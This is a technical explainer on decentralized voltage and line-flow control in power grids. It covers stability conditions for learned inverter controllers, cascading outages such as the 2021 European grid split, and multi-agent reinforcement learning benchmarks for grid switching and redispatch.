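In steady operation every agent on a grid measures the same frequency, but each one measures a different voltage. An inverter's voltage reading depends on its own output, the output of every other inverter on its feeder (the branching line that carries power from a substation to customers), and how much power those customers are using. As with frequency, an agent can't tell from its reading what caused an error or which other agents are about to correct it.

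### Why solar export raises the voltage

The substation holds the voltage at its end of the feeder near the rated value. Along each line, the voltage then drops by roughly

$$rP + xQ$$

in per unit. Here $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power flowing away from the substation, $r$ is the line's resistance, and $x$ is its reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the line's magnetic field. In the evening $P$ is positive and the voltage falls with distance. Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, simulated a feeder of homes with 3-kilowatt solar panels, and at the far end the voltage fell below 0.95 p.u. as demand rose and solar output faded.

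When the panels produce more than the homes use, power flows back toward the substation and $P$ becomes negative. The voltage then rises along the line instead of dropping, so the customers furthest from the substation get the highest voltage. An inverter that absorbs reactive power draws it from the substation, which makes $Q$ positive and lowers the voltage.

In a simple example, a feeder's trunk line splits into two short branches, each with a solar inverter at its end. The trunk has a resistance and a reactance of 0.3 per unit each, and each branch has 0.1 of both. If both inverters export 0.1 per unit of active power, the trunk carries 0.2. The voltage rises by 0.06 along the trunk and by another 0.01 along each branch, so both inverters sit at 1.07 p.u., above the usual limit of 1.05. If each then absorbs 0.03 of reactive power, the voltage falls by 0.021, to just under the limit. Most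 of that drop occurs on the trunk, which the inverters share, so each inverter also changes the other's voltage.

### The feeder as a linear model

Adding up the drops between the substation and every bus gives a model of the whole feeder:

$$v = Rp + Xq + \mathbf{1}$$

Here $v$ is the list of voltages, $p$ and $q$ list the active and reactive power that each bus injects (negative for consumption), and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, the rated voltage. The matrix entry $X_{ij}$ gives the rise in voltage at bus $i$ for each unit of reactive power injected at bus $j$. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, give the rule for these entries. $X_{ij}$ is the total reactance of the lines that the paths from the substation to $i$ and to $j$ have in common, doubled if the model uses squared voltages. The entries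 of $R$ follow the same rule with resistances. For the feeder above,

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.3 is the shared trunk, and the 0.4 is the trunk plus the inverter's own branch.

The model ignores line losses and assumes that voltages stay near 1 p.u. In *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) compared the model with the full power-flow equations on data from a 1,072-node section of a Vermont feeder. The largest error in their 2024 test sample was 0.005 p.u., a tenth of the distance between the rated voltage and the limit.

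On a feeder that branches like a tree, $X$ is positive definite, meaning $q^\top X q$ is positive for any non-zero pattern of reactive power $q$. It equals the sum, over all lines, of each line's reactance times the square of its reactive power flow, so it cannot be negative. All the proofs below depend on this property.

Many distribution networks have no communication fast enough for real-time control, so each inverter adjusts its reactive power step by step from its own voltage:

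$$q(t+1) = q(t) - u(v(t))$$

The policy $u$ is positive when the voltage is too high. Unlike droop control, it keeps adjusting the output until the voltage error is gone.

Let $\Delta v = v - \mathbf{1}$ be the deviation from the rated voltage, and treat $u$ as a function of that deviation. The linear model gives $\Delta v(t) = Rp + Xq(t)$. If the active power $p$ stays the same during the step, then

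$$\Delta v(t+1) = Rp + X\bigl(q(t) - u(\Delta v(t))\bigr) = \Delta v(t) - X\,u(\Delta v(t))$$

Loads and sunshine determine the starting error, but whether it shrinks or grows depends only on $X$ and the policies.

### One inverter converges, two diverge

If one inverter on the example feeder uses the simplest policy, $u = 4\,\Delta v$, and the other is switched off, each step changes the deviation from $\Delta v$ to $\Delta v - 0.4 \times 4\,\Delta v = -0.6\,\Delta v$. The voltage overshoots its rated value at every step, but each deviation is 40% smaller than the last.

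If the second inverter is also on, with the same policy, and both voltages start 2% too high, each inverter changes its reactive power by 0.08. That lowers its own voltage by 0.032 and its neighbour's by 0.024, so the voltage at each bus falls by 0.056, although the error was 0.02. Each step multiplies the common deviation by $1 - 4 \times 0.7 = -1.8$.

| Step | Voltage with one inverter (p.u.) | Voltage with two inverters (p.u.) |
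|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 1.007 | 1.065 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.883 |

The pair's voltage error exceeds the 5% limit after two steps. An error shrinks only if the total correction is less than twice the error. For one inverter that allows gains up to $2/0.4 = 5$, and for two inverters with equal gains it allows $2/0.7$, about 2.9. A manufacturer who tested an inverter with a gain of 4 on this feeder while the other was switched off would see no problem. If one voltage is too high and the other too low, the inverters mostly cancel each other's effect on the trunk, and the error shrinks to 60% of its previous size at each step. The instability occurs only when both voltages err in the same direction, as they do on a sunny afternoon.

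The limit on each inverter's gain falls as more inverters join. With ten on identical branches of the same trunk, the effective gain on the common deviation is $0.1 + 10 \times 0.3 = 3.1$ times each inverter's gain, so each inverter's gain has to stay below about 0.65. The time between steps limits the inverters' total gain, as the delay did for the agents in the frequency example, because each inverter acts on a reading taken before the others responded.

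Simulations of larger networks with hand-designed inverter settings show the same instability. Russell and colleagues optimised the response curves of 30 solar inverters on the Vermont feeder so that the feeder was only just stable. When they made every curve 10% steeper, the voltages swung more and more widely until they exceeded the grid's physical limits. *Power Flow Solvability with Volt-Var Controlled Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) lists control instability and voltage oscillation among the known problems of inverters that respond to local voltage. *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments* (2026) adds that inverters in different control modes can interact badly as their number grows.

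### A slope limit for each inverter

Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, turned the gain limit into a condition on neural networks. Each inverter has its own curve $u_i$, which takes its voltage deviation and returns a change in reactive power. Let $k_1, \dots, k_N$ be positive numbers, one for each bus, with

$$\mathrm{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}$$

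where $\mathrm{diag}(k)$ is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and $A \prec B$ means that $B - A$ is positive definite. The theorem covers any set of curves that pass through zero and have slopes between 0 and $k_i$. With such curves the rated voltage is locally exponentially stable, so small deviations die away at a fixed percentage rate or faster. The proof takes four steps.

1. Near the rated voltage, each curve is almost a straight line with some slope $d_i$. Collecting the slopes in a diagonal matrix $D$ gives $\Delta v(t+1) \approx (I - XD)\,\Delta v(t)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
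2. The eigenvalues of $I - XD$ are the factors by which particular patterns of deviation grow or shrink. In the example they are −1.8 for the shared error and 0.6 for the opposite one. All deviations die away if every factor lies strictly between −1 and 1.
3. These eigenvalues are the same as those of the symmetric matrix $I - D^{1/2}XD^{1/2}$, so they are real numbers.
4. Because $X$ is positive definite and the slopes are positive, every eigenvalue is below 1. Because $D \prec \mathrm{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}$, every eigenvalue is above −1.

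Positive slopes prevent an inverter from pushing the voltage the wrong way, and the upper bounds prevent the group from over-correcting. The theorem is stated for small deviations, but within the linear model the same bounds ensure stability for deviations of any size, because they make $\Delta v^\top X^{-1} \Delta v$ fall at every step. The restriction matters on a real feeder, which is not linear.

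For the two-inverter feeder, the matrix condition comes down to

$$0.8\,(k_1 + k_2) - 0.07\,k_1 k_2 < 4$$

with both numbers below 5. If the second inverter's limit is close to zero, the first may go up to nearly 5. If they are equal, each may go up to 2.9. If the first has a limit of 4, the second must stay below about 1.5. This is a limit on the joint action, like the one on the two sellers in the triangle of towns, except that it applies to the policies themselves and not to individual decisions.

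### Dividing the limit and building it in

The inverters do not communicate during training either, so each needs a fixed limit that is safe whatever the others learn. Earlier work gave every bus the same limit, $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. This is the best choice for two identical branches, but it is much stricter than necessary on a feeder where the inverters sit at different distances from the substation.

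Suppose one inverter is close to the substation, with a reactance of 0.1 on its path, and another is further along the same line, with a total of 0.5. The uniform limit is 3.8 for each. Cui, Li and Zhang instead choose the limits by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i \log k_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}$$

With equal weights $w_i$, this maximizes the product of the limits, and so the size of the space of permitted policies. In the example, the near inverter gets a limit of 13.8 and the far one 2.8. The far inverter's range shrinks by about a quarter, while the near one's more than triples. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) similarly concludes, for hand-set curves, that inverters on long rural lines need gentler slopes, especially towards the end, and that giving every inverter the same slope risks instability.

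Far inverters often face the worst voltages, though, so the division that leaves the most freedom overall may not control voltage best. The weights are there to adjust the division. Cui, Li and Zhang suggest a small weight for a bus with little capacity to regulate voltage and a larger one for a bus at the head of a branch. They also suggest lowering the weight of any inverter whose learned curve stays far below its limit, which leaves more room for the others.

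Each network represents its curve as a chain of straight segments, as the frequency agents' networks did, but the code now keeps every slope between 0 and $k_i$ instead of only above 0. If $k_i$ is 2.9, a curve could have slopes of 2.5, 1.0 and 2.8, but not 3.5. The policies therefore stay within the limits throughout training.

Cui, Li and Zhang tested this in simulation on a standard 33-bus feeder. Each agent learned from its own voltages, actions and costs, with no central critic. The cost was the sum of the absolute voltage deviations and a small penalty for control effort. The costs converged for all the controllers, but the networks trained without slope limits caused large voltage oscillations when the researchers ran them. The unconstrained frequency agents had failed in the same way.

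| Controller on the 33-bus feeder | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Linear rule with the best learned gain | 0.44 |
| Neural network, same slope limit at every bus | 0.38 |
| Neural network, optimised slope limits | 0.36 |

The optimised limits cut the average cost by about 5% compared with the uniform limit and by about 18% compared with linear control. Most of the 18% came from replacing straight-line control rules with curved ones. The 5% is calculated from two rounded figures that differ by 0.02, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. It also comes from a single simulated feeder.

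### What the guarantee costs

Fixed slope limits, like the fixed cap on the two sellers, leave part of the safe range unused. On the two-inverter feeder, each inverter keeps its slope below 2.9 even on days when the other is switched off and a slope of 5 would be safe. Simplified stability conditions restrict the slopes further. Russell and colleagues compared the exact condition for their inverters with two stricter ones that are easier to compute, and the strictest gave the worst voltages.

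How steep a curve may be also depends on the update rule. The American standard for connecting inverters, IEEE 1547, describes a rule without memory, in which the inverter reads the voltage and sets its reactive power directly from a curve. If both inverters on the example feeder use $q = -k\,\Delta v$, each step multiplies the common deviation, measured from the point where it would settle, by $-0.7k$. So $k$ has to stay below about 1.4. A disturbance then settles at $1/(1+0.7k)$ of its original size, which means that more than half of it always remains. The inverters can avoid this by moving only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the curve's value at each step:

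$$q(t+1) = q(t) + \epsilon\,\bigl(\phi(v(t)) - q(t)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ is the curve. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the same two inverters can use slopes up to 27 and leave only 5% of the disturbance. Russell and colleagues saw a comparable effect on the Vermont feeder, where moving in small steps let them make the curves 25 times steeper, usually improved the voltages, and cut the average settling time from 389 steps to about 9.

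Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, built a learned controller on this rule. They did not use reinforcement learning. They solved the optimal power flow for many combinations of load and sunshine, and trained each inverter's network to reproduce its own optimal reactive power from its own voltage. Each curve must never rise with voltage, must have a bounded slope, and must stay within what the inverter can supply. Any such set of curves has exactly one steady state, and in the linear model the voltages reach it from any starting point if

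$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{(\lVert X\rVert L + 1)^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of any curve and $\lVert X\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. A new setting always lies between two permitted ones, so an inverter never receives a command that it cannot carry out. The proofs of Cui, Li and Zhang and of Feng and colleagues leave out this limit on an inverter's total reactive power, although it matters on every sunny day.

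This condition includes a safety margin. For two inverters with a slope of 4 on the example feeder, it allows $\epsilon$ up to 0.14, although with straight-line curves the pair would stay stable up to 0.53. In simulations of a 37-bus feeder with five solar plants, the condition gave a limit of 0.37. Reactive power converged at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and failed to converge at 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so exceeding the limit can prevent convergence but does not always do so.

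Under changing loads and sunshine, these controllers ended about 6% above the optimum when the cost weighted voltage deviations and power losses equally. Linear droop ended 28% above it, and no control 96%. When the cost counted only voltage deviations, the learned controllers ended 64% above the optimum and droop 200%. When it counted only losses, droop did worse than no control.

Somebody also has to know $X$. Cui, Li and Zhang assume that the operator can estimate it from smart-meter records, which meters may send as rarely as once a day. Feng and colleagues instead write the policy as a rate of change multiplied by the time between updates, $\Delta T$. Their agents need no network model to satisfy the condition that the rate always falls as the voltage rises. They also give a limit on the slope that depends on $\Delta T$ and disappears as $\Delta T$ approaches zero. On the two-inverter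 feeder, a slope of 100 is safe with $\Delta T = 0.01$ and unstable with $\Delta T = 0.1$. Their design therefore replaces the need for network data with the need to know that updates are fast enough, which is much easier to satisfy but still depends on the feeder. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, let each inverter tune its gain from its own voltage record, but within preset bounds chosen for stability.

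In exchange, Feng and colleagues report larger improvements than the 33-bus study. On simulated single-phase and three-phase test feeders, their agents cut transient cost by more than 26.7% and recovery time by 23.6% on average compared with a linear policy. Standard reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage. The two studies used different feeders, cost functions and linear baselines, so comparing their percentages does not show which method is better.

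All these proofs use the linear model. Stability in that model carries over to the real, nonlinear equations only for starting points near the steady state, and none of these studies works out how near. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues do use the nonlinear equations in their test simulations, which is some reassurance. The proofs also assume that load and sunshine stay constant while the inverters settle. Outdated network data is a separate problem, since operators often reconfigure distribution feeders.

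### What communication adds

The 64% gap in the voltage-only case arises because a curve based only on local voltage must set the same reactive power for the same reading, whatever caused it. An inverter can read 1.03 p.u. because its own panels are producing a lot or because a neighbour's are, and the best reactive power differs between the two cases. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues found that this conflict was much worse when the objective put more weight on voltage.

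Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, let inverters use their neighbours' voltages as well and kept the stability proof. The older condition required each curve on its own to fall as the voltage rises. Theirs applies to the group. For any two sets of voltages $v$ and $v'$,

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v')\bigr)(v_i - v_i') \le 0$$

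One inverter may break the rule between two particular situations if others compensate. The condition does not restrict the communication network, which can connect all the inverters, a few of them or none, and need not follow the power lines. If no inverter communicates, the condition reduces to the old one.

To satisfy the condition by construction, the method groups inverters that can all exchange readings with one another. It trains one neural network $g$ per group, which takes the group's voltages and returns a single number. The network's structure makes $g$ convex whatever its weights. An inverter's target is the negative of the slope of $g$ with respect to its own voltage, summed over all the groups it belongs to. The slope of a convex function in any direction never decreases along that direction, which is the group condition with the sign reversed. With its neighbours' readings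 held fixed, an inverter still absorbs more as its own voltage rises, but it can respond differently to the same local voltage when its neighbours' voltages differ.

The step size must again be below $2/(1 + L^2\lVert X\rVert^2)$. For the two-inverter feeder with a slope of 4, that bound is about 0.23, compared with 0.14 from the earlier proof.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues tested this on a 49-bus simulation of the campus microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, using real load and solar data that they scaled to cause large voltage deviations. They trained the controllers to copy optimal power flow on data from 22 days of February 2020 and ran them on data from the 29th. The objective function combined voltage deviations with power losses.

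| Communication among the 13 solar inverters | Cost over the day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No voltage control | 2.376 | – |
| None | 0.772 | 67.5% |
| Five separate groups, two of them a single inverter | 0.758 | 68.1% |
| Two overlapping groups | 0.721 | 69.6% |
| Every inverter with every other | 0.699 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow with data from the whole network | 0.456 | 80.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from having stable local controllers. Full communication closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap to the optimum, and the sparse version closes about a twentieth. Yuan, Feng and colleagues say the rest of the gap remains because the 13 inverters still have no information about the other buses and because the stability condition restricts the policies. They suggest that the most valuable links would connect distant buses with serious voltage problems to buses with spare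 reactive power.

Messages can also be wrong or late. The proof shows that bounded errors cause bounded voltage deviations, which grow with the size of the error. Adding 1% noise to the voltage measurements raised the cost by less than half a percent in every configuration. The tests did not include late or lost messages.

A smaller gap is that the proof assumes the targets already respect the inverters' limits, while in the implementation a separate step clips each target to what its inverter can supply. This is harmless with purely local curves, because clipping never makes a falling curve rise. When targets depend on neighbours' readings, clipping can break the group condition, because an inverter at its limit can no longer respond to compensate for the others.

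| Learned controller | What each inverter uses | Network data needed for the proof | Limits on total reactive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, Li and Zhang | Own voltage | $X$, to set the slope limits | Not in the proof |
| Feng and colleagues | Own voltage | None if updates are fast enough | Not in the proof |
| Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues | Own voltage | The size of $X$, to set the step | In the proof |
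| Yuan, Feng and colleagues | Own voltage and any readings received | The size of $X$, to set the step | In the proof, except for the clipping step |

Wang and colleagues train agents on simulated feeders of 33, 141 and 322 buses. The agents have no built-in stability condition and learn about voltage limits only through their reward.

### When the reactive power runs out

A stable group of inverters can settle at a voltage outside the limits. In tests by Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues, the lowest voltage fell slightly below the limit when the objective counted only power losses. They also cite earlier work showing that purely local control can end outside the limits even when some setting of the same inverters would have kept every bus within them. On the Vermont feeder, one node remained 6.5% off the rated voltage in the worst hour because no inverter was near enough to help. Adding an inverter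 there reduced the largest deviation to 4%.

Sometimes reactive power alone cannot keep the voltage within limits. El Helou, Kalathil and Xie (2020), in *Fully Decentralized Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Photovoltaics in Distribution Grids*, assume that an inverter's active power never exceeds 90% of its capacity, which leaves about 44% of capacity for reactive power in full sun. On the two-inverter feeder, this much reactive power can cancel a little under half of the voltage rise, so the inverters can keep the voltage at or below 1.05 p.u. only while each exports less than about 0.14 p.u. If the lines had twice as much resistance as reactance, the inverters could cancel only about a quarter of the rise. When reactive power cannot hold the voltage limit, the panels have to export less, no matter what the agents have learned or how stable they are.

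El Helou and colleagues therefore gave each agent control of both active and reactive power. The reward increased with the solar energy delivered and decreased when voltages left a tolerance band, and the utility chooses the relative weight of the two terms. In simulations of a 240-node network based on a real one in the American Midwest, the agents learned to draw only part of the available solar power when drawing all of it would have pushed the voltage too high and reactive power was short. Cutting active power lowers the voltage directly and frees capacity for reactive power. Training pooled all agents' observations, but each agent then ran on local measurements alone. The design has no stability proof, and the slope conditions above do not cover it because they assume that active power stays constant while the inverters adjust.

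## Line limits: switching, redispatch and cascading outages

Cutting solar output is the last resort when the voltage on a street is too high, but it also reduces the load on power lines. Transmission grid operators can also reroute power, at much lower cost, by changing how lines and substations connect. Learning agents can do both, but mistakes with either can spread because the power from a failed line immediately shifts to the remaining lines.

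### When one line trips

Suppose three identical lines run side by side between two towns. Each has a thermal limit of 100 megawatts and carries 80, for a total of 240. Then a tree touches one line and a relay disconnects it. Generation and demand have not changed, so the other two lines now carry 120 megawatts each, 20% over their limit. Unless somebody reduces the flow, they trip as well. If one trips first, the last line carries all 240 megawatts and fails even sooner. This chain of failures is a cascading outage.

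Every line was within its limit at the start, but a single fault could have taken out the whole connection. The N−1 rule forbids such states. Any two of the three lines must be able to carry the full load, so together the three may carry at most 200 megawatts, or about 67 each. This leaves a third of their capacity in reserve.

In a meshed network the flow of a lost line doesn't split evenly. To a good approximation, line $\ell$ carries

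$$f_\ell' = f_\ell + d_{\ell k}\,f_k$$

after line $k$ trips, where $f$ stands for the flows before the fault. The factor $d_{\ell k}$ is the share of the lost flow that moves to line $\ell$. It depends on the layout and the impedances of the network. For the three parallel lines it is one half.

The triangle of towns shows what this means for separate agents. Generators at A and C both sell to B, and each line can carry 80 megawatts. If the line from A to B trips, everything A sells has to travel through C, and the line from C to B carries both sales. If the line from C to B trips, both sales use the line from A to B. N−1 security therefore requires

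$$p_A + p_C \le 80$$

The fixed cap that keeps each seller safe whatever the other does falls from 80 megawatts to 40.

### How real cascades unfold

On 8 January 2021 a cascade split the continental European grid in two. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) traces it to a substation at Ernestinovo in Croatia, where a switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars. A large flow from the Balkans towards north-western Europe passed through the coupler and set off several alarms. The dispatchers judged the situation stable because their forecasts showed no further increase. At 14:04:25 an overcurrent relay opened the coupler. Its flow moved to transformers in the same substation, which tripped, and then to neighbouring lines, including one in Serbia that also tripped.

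By then the generators on the two sides were close to losing synchronism, and they lost it when the Serbian line tripped. Within 20 seconds, relays had disconnected every line along a path from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic. The north-west was short of 5,800 megawatts, and its frequency fell to 49.74 hertz. The south-east had a surplus of the same size, and its frequency rose to 50.6 hertz. Operators reconnected the two halves about an hour later.

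The Croatian operator's grid model represented the two busbars as a single point, so automatic N−1 checks could not include the loss of the coupler. An agent trained on that model could not have learned about it either.

A blackout in the Balkans on 21 June 2024 began on a grid that had passed its N−1 checks. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited at 12:09 because it was too close to vegetation. Twelve minutes later, a line between Albania and Greece failed for the same reason. Overcurrent relays then disconnected three more lines, and the voltage collapsed in Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and part of Croatia. One root cause was that, after the first outage, nobody had detected which lines the next one would overload. A grid usually stops being N−1 secure once it loses a component,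 and operators then have to restore security for the remaining grid.

An agent that acts every five minutes can prevent a cascade but cannot stop one that is already under way. It would have had two or three chances to act between the two faults in 2024, but none during the 20 seconds in 2021.

### Redispatch, curtailment and switching

Redispatch changes the output of power stations to relieve an overloaded line. When A and C each sell 90 megawatts to B, both lines into B carry 90, which is 10 over the limit. The operator can tell A and C to produce 10 megawatts less each and pay a more expensive generator at B to produce 20 more. Curtailment is the same measure for wind and solar plants, which can only be turned down. Both measures cost money because operators compensate the plants and buy replacement power.

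Switching changes the network instead. Suppose that only A sells 90 megawatts, that the direct line to B can carry 100, and that the lines through C can carry 25 each. A third of the power, 30 megawatts, flows through C and overloads both of those lines. Redispatch would have to cut A's output by 15 megawatts. Opening the line from A to C sends all 90 megawatts along the direct line, within its limit, and no generator has to change its output. However, switching only helps if another path has room. It cannot help when A and C both sell 90 megawatts, because the total of 180 exceeds the combined limit of the two lines into B.

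Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that switching uses circuit breakers that the grid already has, many of which can withstand tens of thousands of operations. Switching also affects flows across a wide area, whereas changing one generator or load has a more local effect. This makes switching powerful, but it also means that an agent can overload a line far outside the area it observes.

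A grid with open lines also has fewer alternative paths. In the example, the three towns now form a chain, and losing either remaining line cuts one of them off. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes the same trade-off for real operators, where many switching actions can greatly reduce redispatch but move the grid into less secure and less familiar states.

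Switching inside a substation offers far more options than opening lines. The substations in the main simulators have two busbars, and each element (the end of a line, a generator or a load) connects to one of them. Moving some elements to the second busbar splits the substation into two separate nodes and reroutes the power around it. With $n$ elements there are $2^n$ assignments. Swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing electrically, which halves the number, and one of the remaining layouts is the normal one with everything on a single busbar. That leaves

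$$2^{\,n-1} - 1$$

ways to split the substation. Seven elements give 63, and 17 elements give 65,535.

### Single agents: the competitions and RL2Grid

Most research on learned switching grew out of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held between 2019 and 2023. Contestants had to keep a simulated transmission grid running with a single controller. The competitions used Grid2Op, the simulator of the French grid operator RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Grid2Op's test grids, which range from 5 to 118 substations and advance in five-minute steps.

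*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces several standard techniques to the first competition. Contestants removed duplicate actions that differed only in busbar names. They let the controller act only when a line came close to its limit, and simulated the most promising actions before choosing one. Later winners used evolutionary search, tree search (which simulates whole sequences of actions) and reinforcement learning. Hand-written expert systems also finished in the top three several times.

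Zetto and colleagues then tested tree search themselves on the 14-substation grid. Their best agent kept the grid running for 98.43% of a four-week episode on average, compared with 91.80% for a refined version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Taking no action kept it running for 10.5%. The simplest reward, which only distinguished between survival and failure, worked best. Agents that observed only the line loadings learned faster and more steadily than agents that received all the measurements. However, training the tree-search agent took about 40 million steps, compared with about 100,000 for the refined PPO.

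*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with transmission operators, turns the competition format into a standard set of tests for single agents. In the easiest switching tasks, the agent chooses from 50 actions that the researchers selected in advance by simulation. On a grid of 14 substations, PPO alone kept the grid running for 74% of an episode. This rose to 99% when the simulator let the agent act only when a line exceeded 95% of its limit. On grids of 36 and 118 substations, no method exceeded 29%.

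Dividing control of the grid among several agents can reduce the number of actions each must choose from. AIhub's *The power of collaboration* (2023) describes an early attempt with three levels. One agent decides whether to act, a second chooses the substation, and each substation has its own agent that assigns elements to busbars. On a small grid, agents that learned from shared information scored better and more consistently than those that learned independently. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) combines a similar hierarchy with a safety check on each action.

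### Several agents on one transmission grid

The multi-agent test suite *MARL2GRID-TR* by Marchesini and colleagues runs on the same simulator and has three grids.

| Substations | Lines | Agents in the switching task | Episode length | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 3 | Four weeks | Planned maintenance |
| 36 | 59 | 4 | Four weeks | Planned maintenance and sudden line faults |
| 118 | 186 | 11 | One week | Planned maintenance and sudden line faults |

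The zones follow the electrical structure of the grid, with strong connections inside each zone and weak ones between zones, much like the control areas that operators define. Neighbouring agents share some information about the lines that join their zones. On a grid of 118 substations, the zones range from 4 to 21 substations. The number of possible actions depends more on how many elements connect to a single substation than on the size of the zone. One agent with five substations has 65,706 possible actions, while another with six has 52.

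Any sudden faults occur at the start of each five-minute step. All the agents then act at once, the simulator applies planned maintenance, and it computes the new flows with the full alternating-current equations. If a line stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row, the simulator disconnects it, and its flow moves to other lines, as in a real cascade. The episode ends when the grid cannot meet demand or part of the grid is cut off. The score is the fraction of the episode completed, so 1 means the grid survived to the end.

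In the switching task, the shared reward combines survival, spare line capacity and cost. In the redispatch task, regional agents curtail wind and solar plants and operate batteries, while one additional agent adjusts the other generators across the whole grid. That agent observes 1,233 numbers, so control is only partly decentralised. The reward in this task is one minus the average line loading.

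Marchesini and colleagues ran their experiments on the smallest and largest grids and scored the trained controllers on two years of simulated test data.

| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Redispatch, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Reconnect lines when possible, otherwise do nothing | – | 0.34 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| One PPO agent that observes the whole grid | 0.38 | 0.67 |
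| Multi-agent soft actor-critic | – | 0.25 |
| QPLEX | 0.04 | – |
| Multi-agent PPO with a limit on unmet demand and islands | 0.19 | – |
| Multi-agent PPO with a limit on line overloads | 0.04 | – |
| Single PPO agent with the same two limits | 0.04 and 0.01 | – |

Multi-agent PPO uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Soft actor-critic adds a reward for some randomness in the actions, and QPLEX learns how much each agent's action contributes to a shared value.

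A score of 0.79 on the switching task is much better than doing nothing, but it is far from what a grid needs. No episode can score more than 1, so an average of 0.79 means at least a fifth of the test episodes ended in a collapse. The 14-substation grid also has no sudden faults, only maintenance that the agents know about in advance.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.38 does not show that three agents are generally better than one. With preselected actions and the rule of acting only near a limit, the single PPO agent in *RL2Grid* reached 0.99 on 14 substations, though in training, not on the two-year test. The tree-search agent also did very well there. Doing nothing scored 0.105 in the study by Zetto and colleagues and 0.18 here, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable. If the single agent could change only one substation per step, as in *RL2Grid*, the team of three may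 also have benefited from being able to change three.

The rule of acting only near a limit greatly helped the single agent but hurt the team, whose controllers survived only about 20% of an episode on the 14-substation switching task. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule gives agents too few chances to practise switching sequences that require several agents. That seems reasonable, since a team has to discover such a sequence together while a single agent can learn it alone, but they did not test the explanation separately.

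### The constrained agents

Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents with explicit limits, using a penalty that grows during training while the agents break a limit. In one version, the limits apply to unmet demand and islands, which are parts of the grid cut off from the rest. In the other, they apply to overloaded lines and lines that the simulator disconnected because of overloads.

Both sets of agents did badly. The agents with the limit on unmet demand and islands scored 0.19, against 0.18 for doing nothing. They tended to settle on a single change to the network that increased spare line capacity and make no others. The agents with the overload limit scored 0.04, so the grid collapsed much sooner than if they had done nothing.

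The agents did show some promise in respecting the limits themselves, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, at least for overloads. The limit applies to the total number of overloads in an episode, so an agent can meet it either by avoiding overloads for four weeks or by causing an early blackout that leaves little time for them to accumulate. Survival scores and violation counts therefore mean little unless they are read together.

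### Redispatch on the larger grid

Redispatch worked better, even on a grid with 118 substations. Multi-agent PPO kept the grid running twice as long as doing nothing. It was ahead of the single agent after 3 million training steps, but by about 10 million the single agent was somewhat ahead. Soft actor-critic did worse than the simple line-reconnection rule built into its own controller.

Even the best score, 0.67, amounts to less than five days of a simulated week on average. Redispatch is easier than switching because each generator adds one number to the action, while each element at a substation doubles the number of layouts. A small error in a generator's output also usually has a small effect, whereas a wrong switch can redirect a whole line's flow. The setup also mattered. In *RL2Grid*, redispatch agents on the 118-substation grids scored at most 0.25, with a different reward and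 without the rule that reconnects lines.

### Why switching failed on 118 substations

Multi-agent PPO was the best method on the 14-substation grid but failed at switching on the 118-substation grid, where its survival stayed close to zero during training. Doing nothing scored 0.29 in the redispatch test on the same grid, so the learned switching appears to have been worse than no control. The agents made few changes to the network, and those changes did not increase spare capacity. Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons.

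Agents that change the grid's layout have too many actions to explore. Most layouts are useless or harmful, and the useful ones may only work in sequence. The agent with 65,706 actions would need about 33 complete one-week episodes to try each action once, but its episodes were far shorter because the grid collapsed after a few steps. The effect of an action also changes with demand and weather, so trying it once reveals little.

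An action that frees capacity in one zone often overloads a distant line in another. This problem did not appear on the 14-substation grid. Power also flows through zones not involved in the decision, as in the triangle of towns.

An agent's action can affect distant parts of the grid, and the resulting penalty often arrives several steps later. Because each agent observes mostly its own zone and all agents share the penalty, an agent has little information for judging whether its own action caused it. This is a general difficulty of learning in teams.

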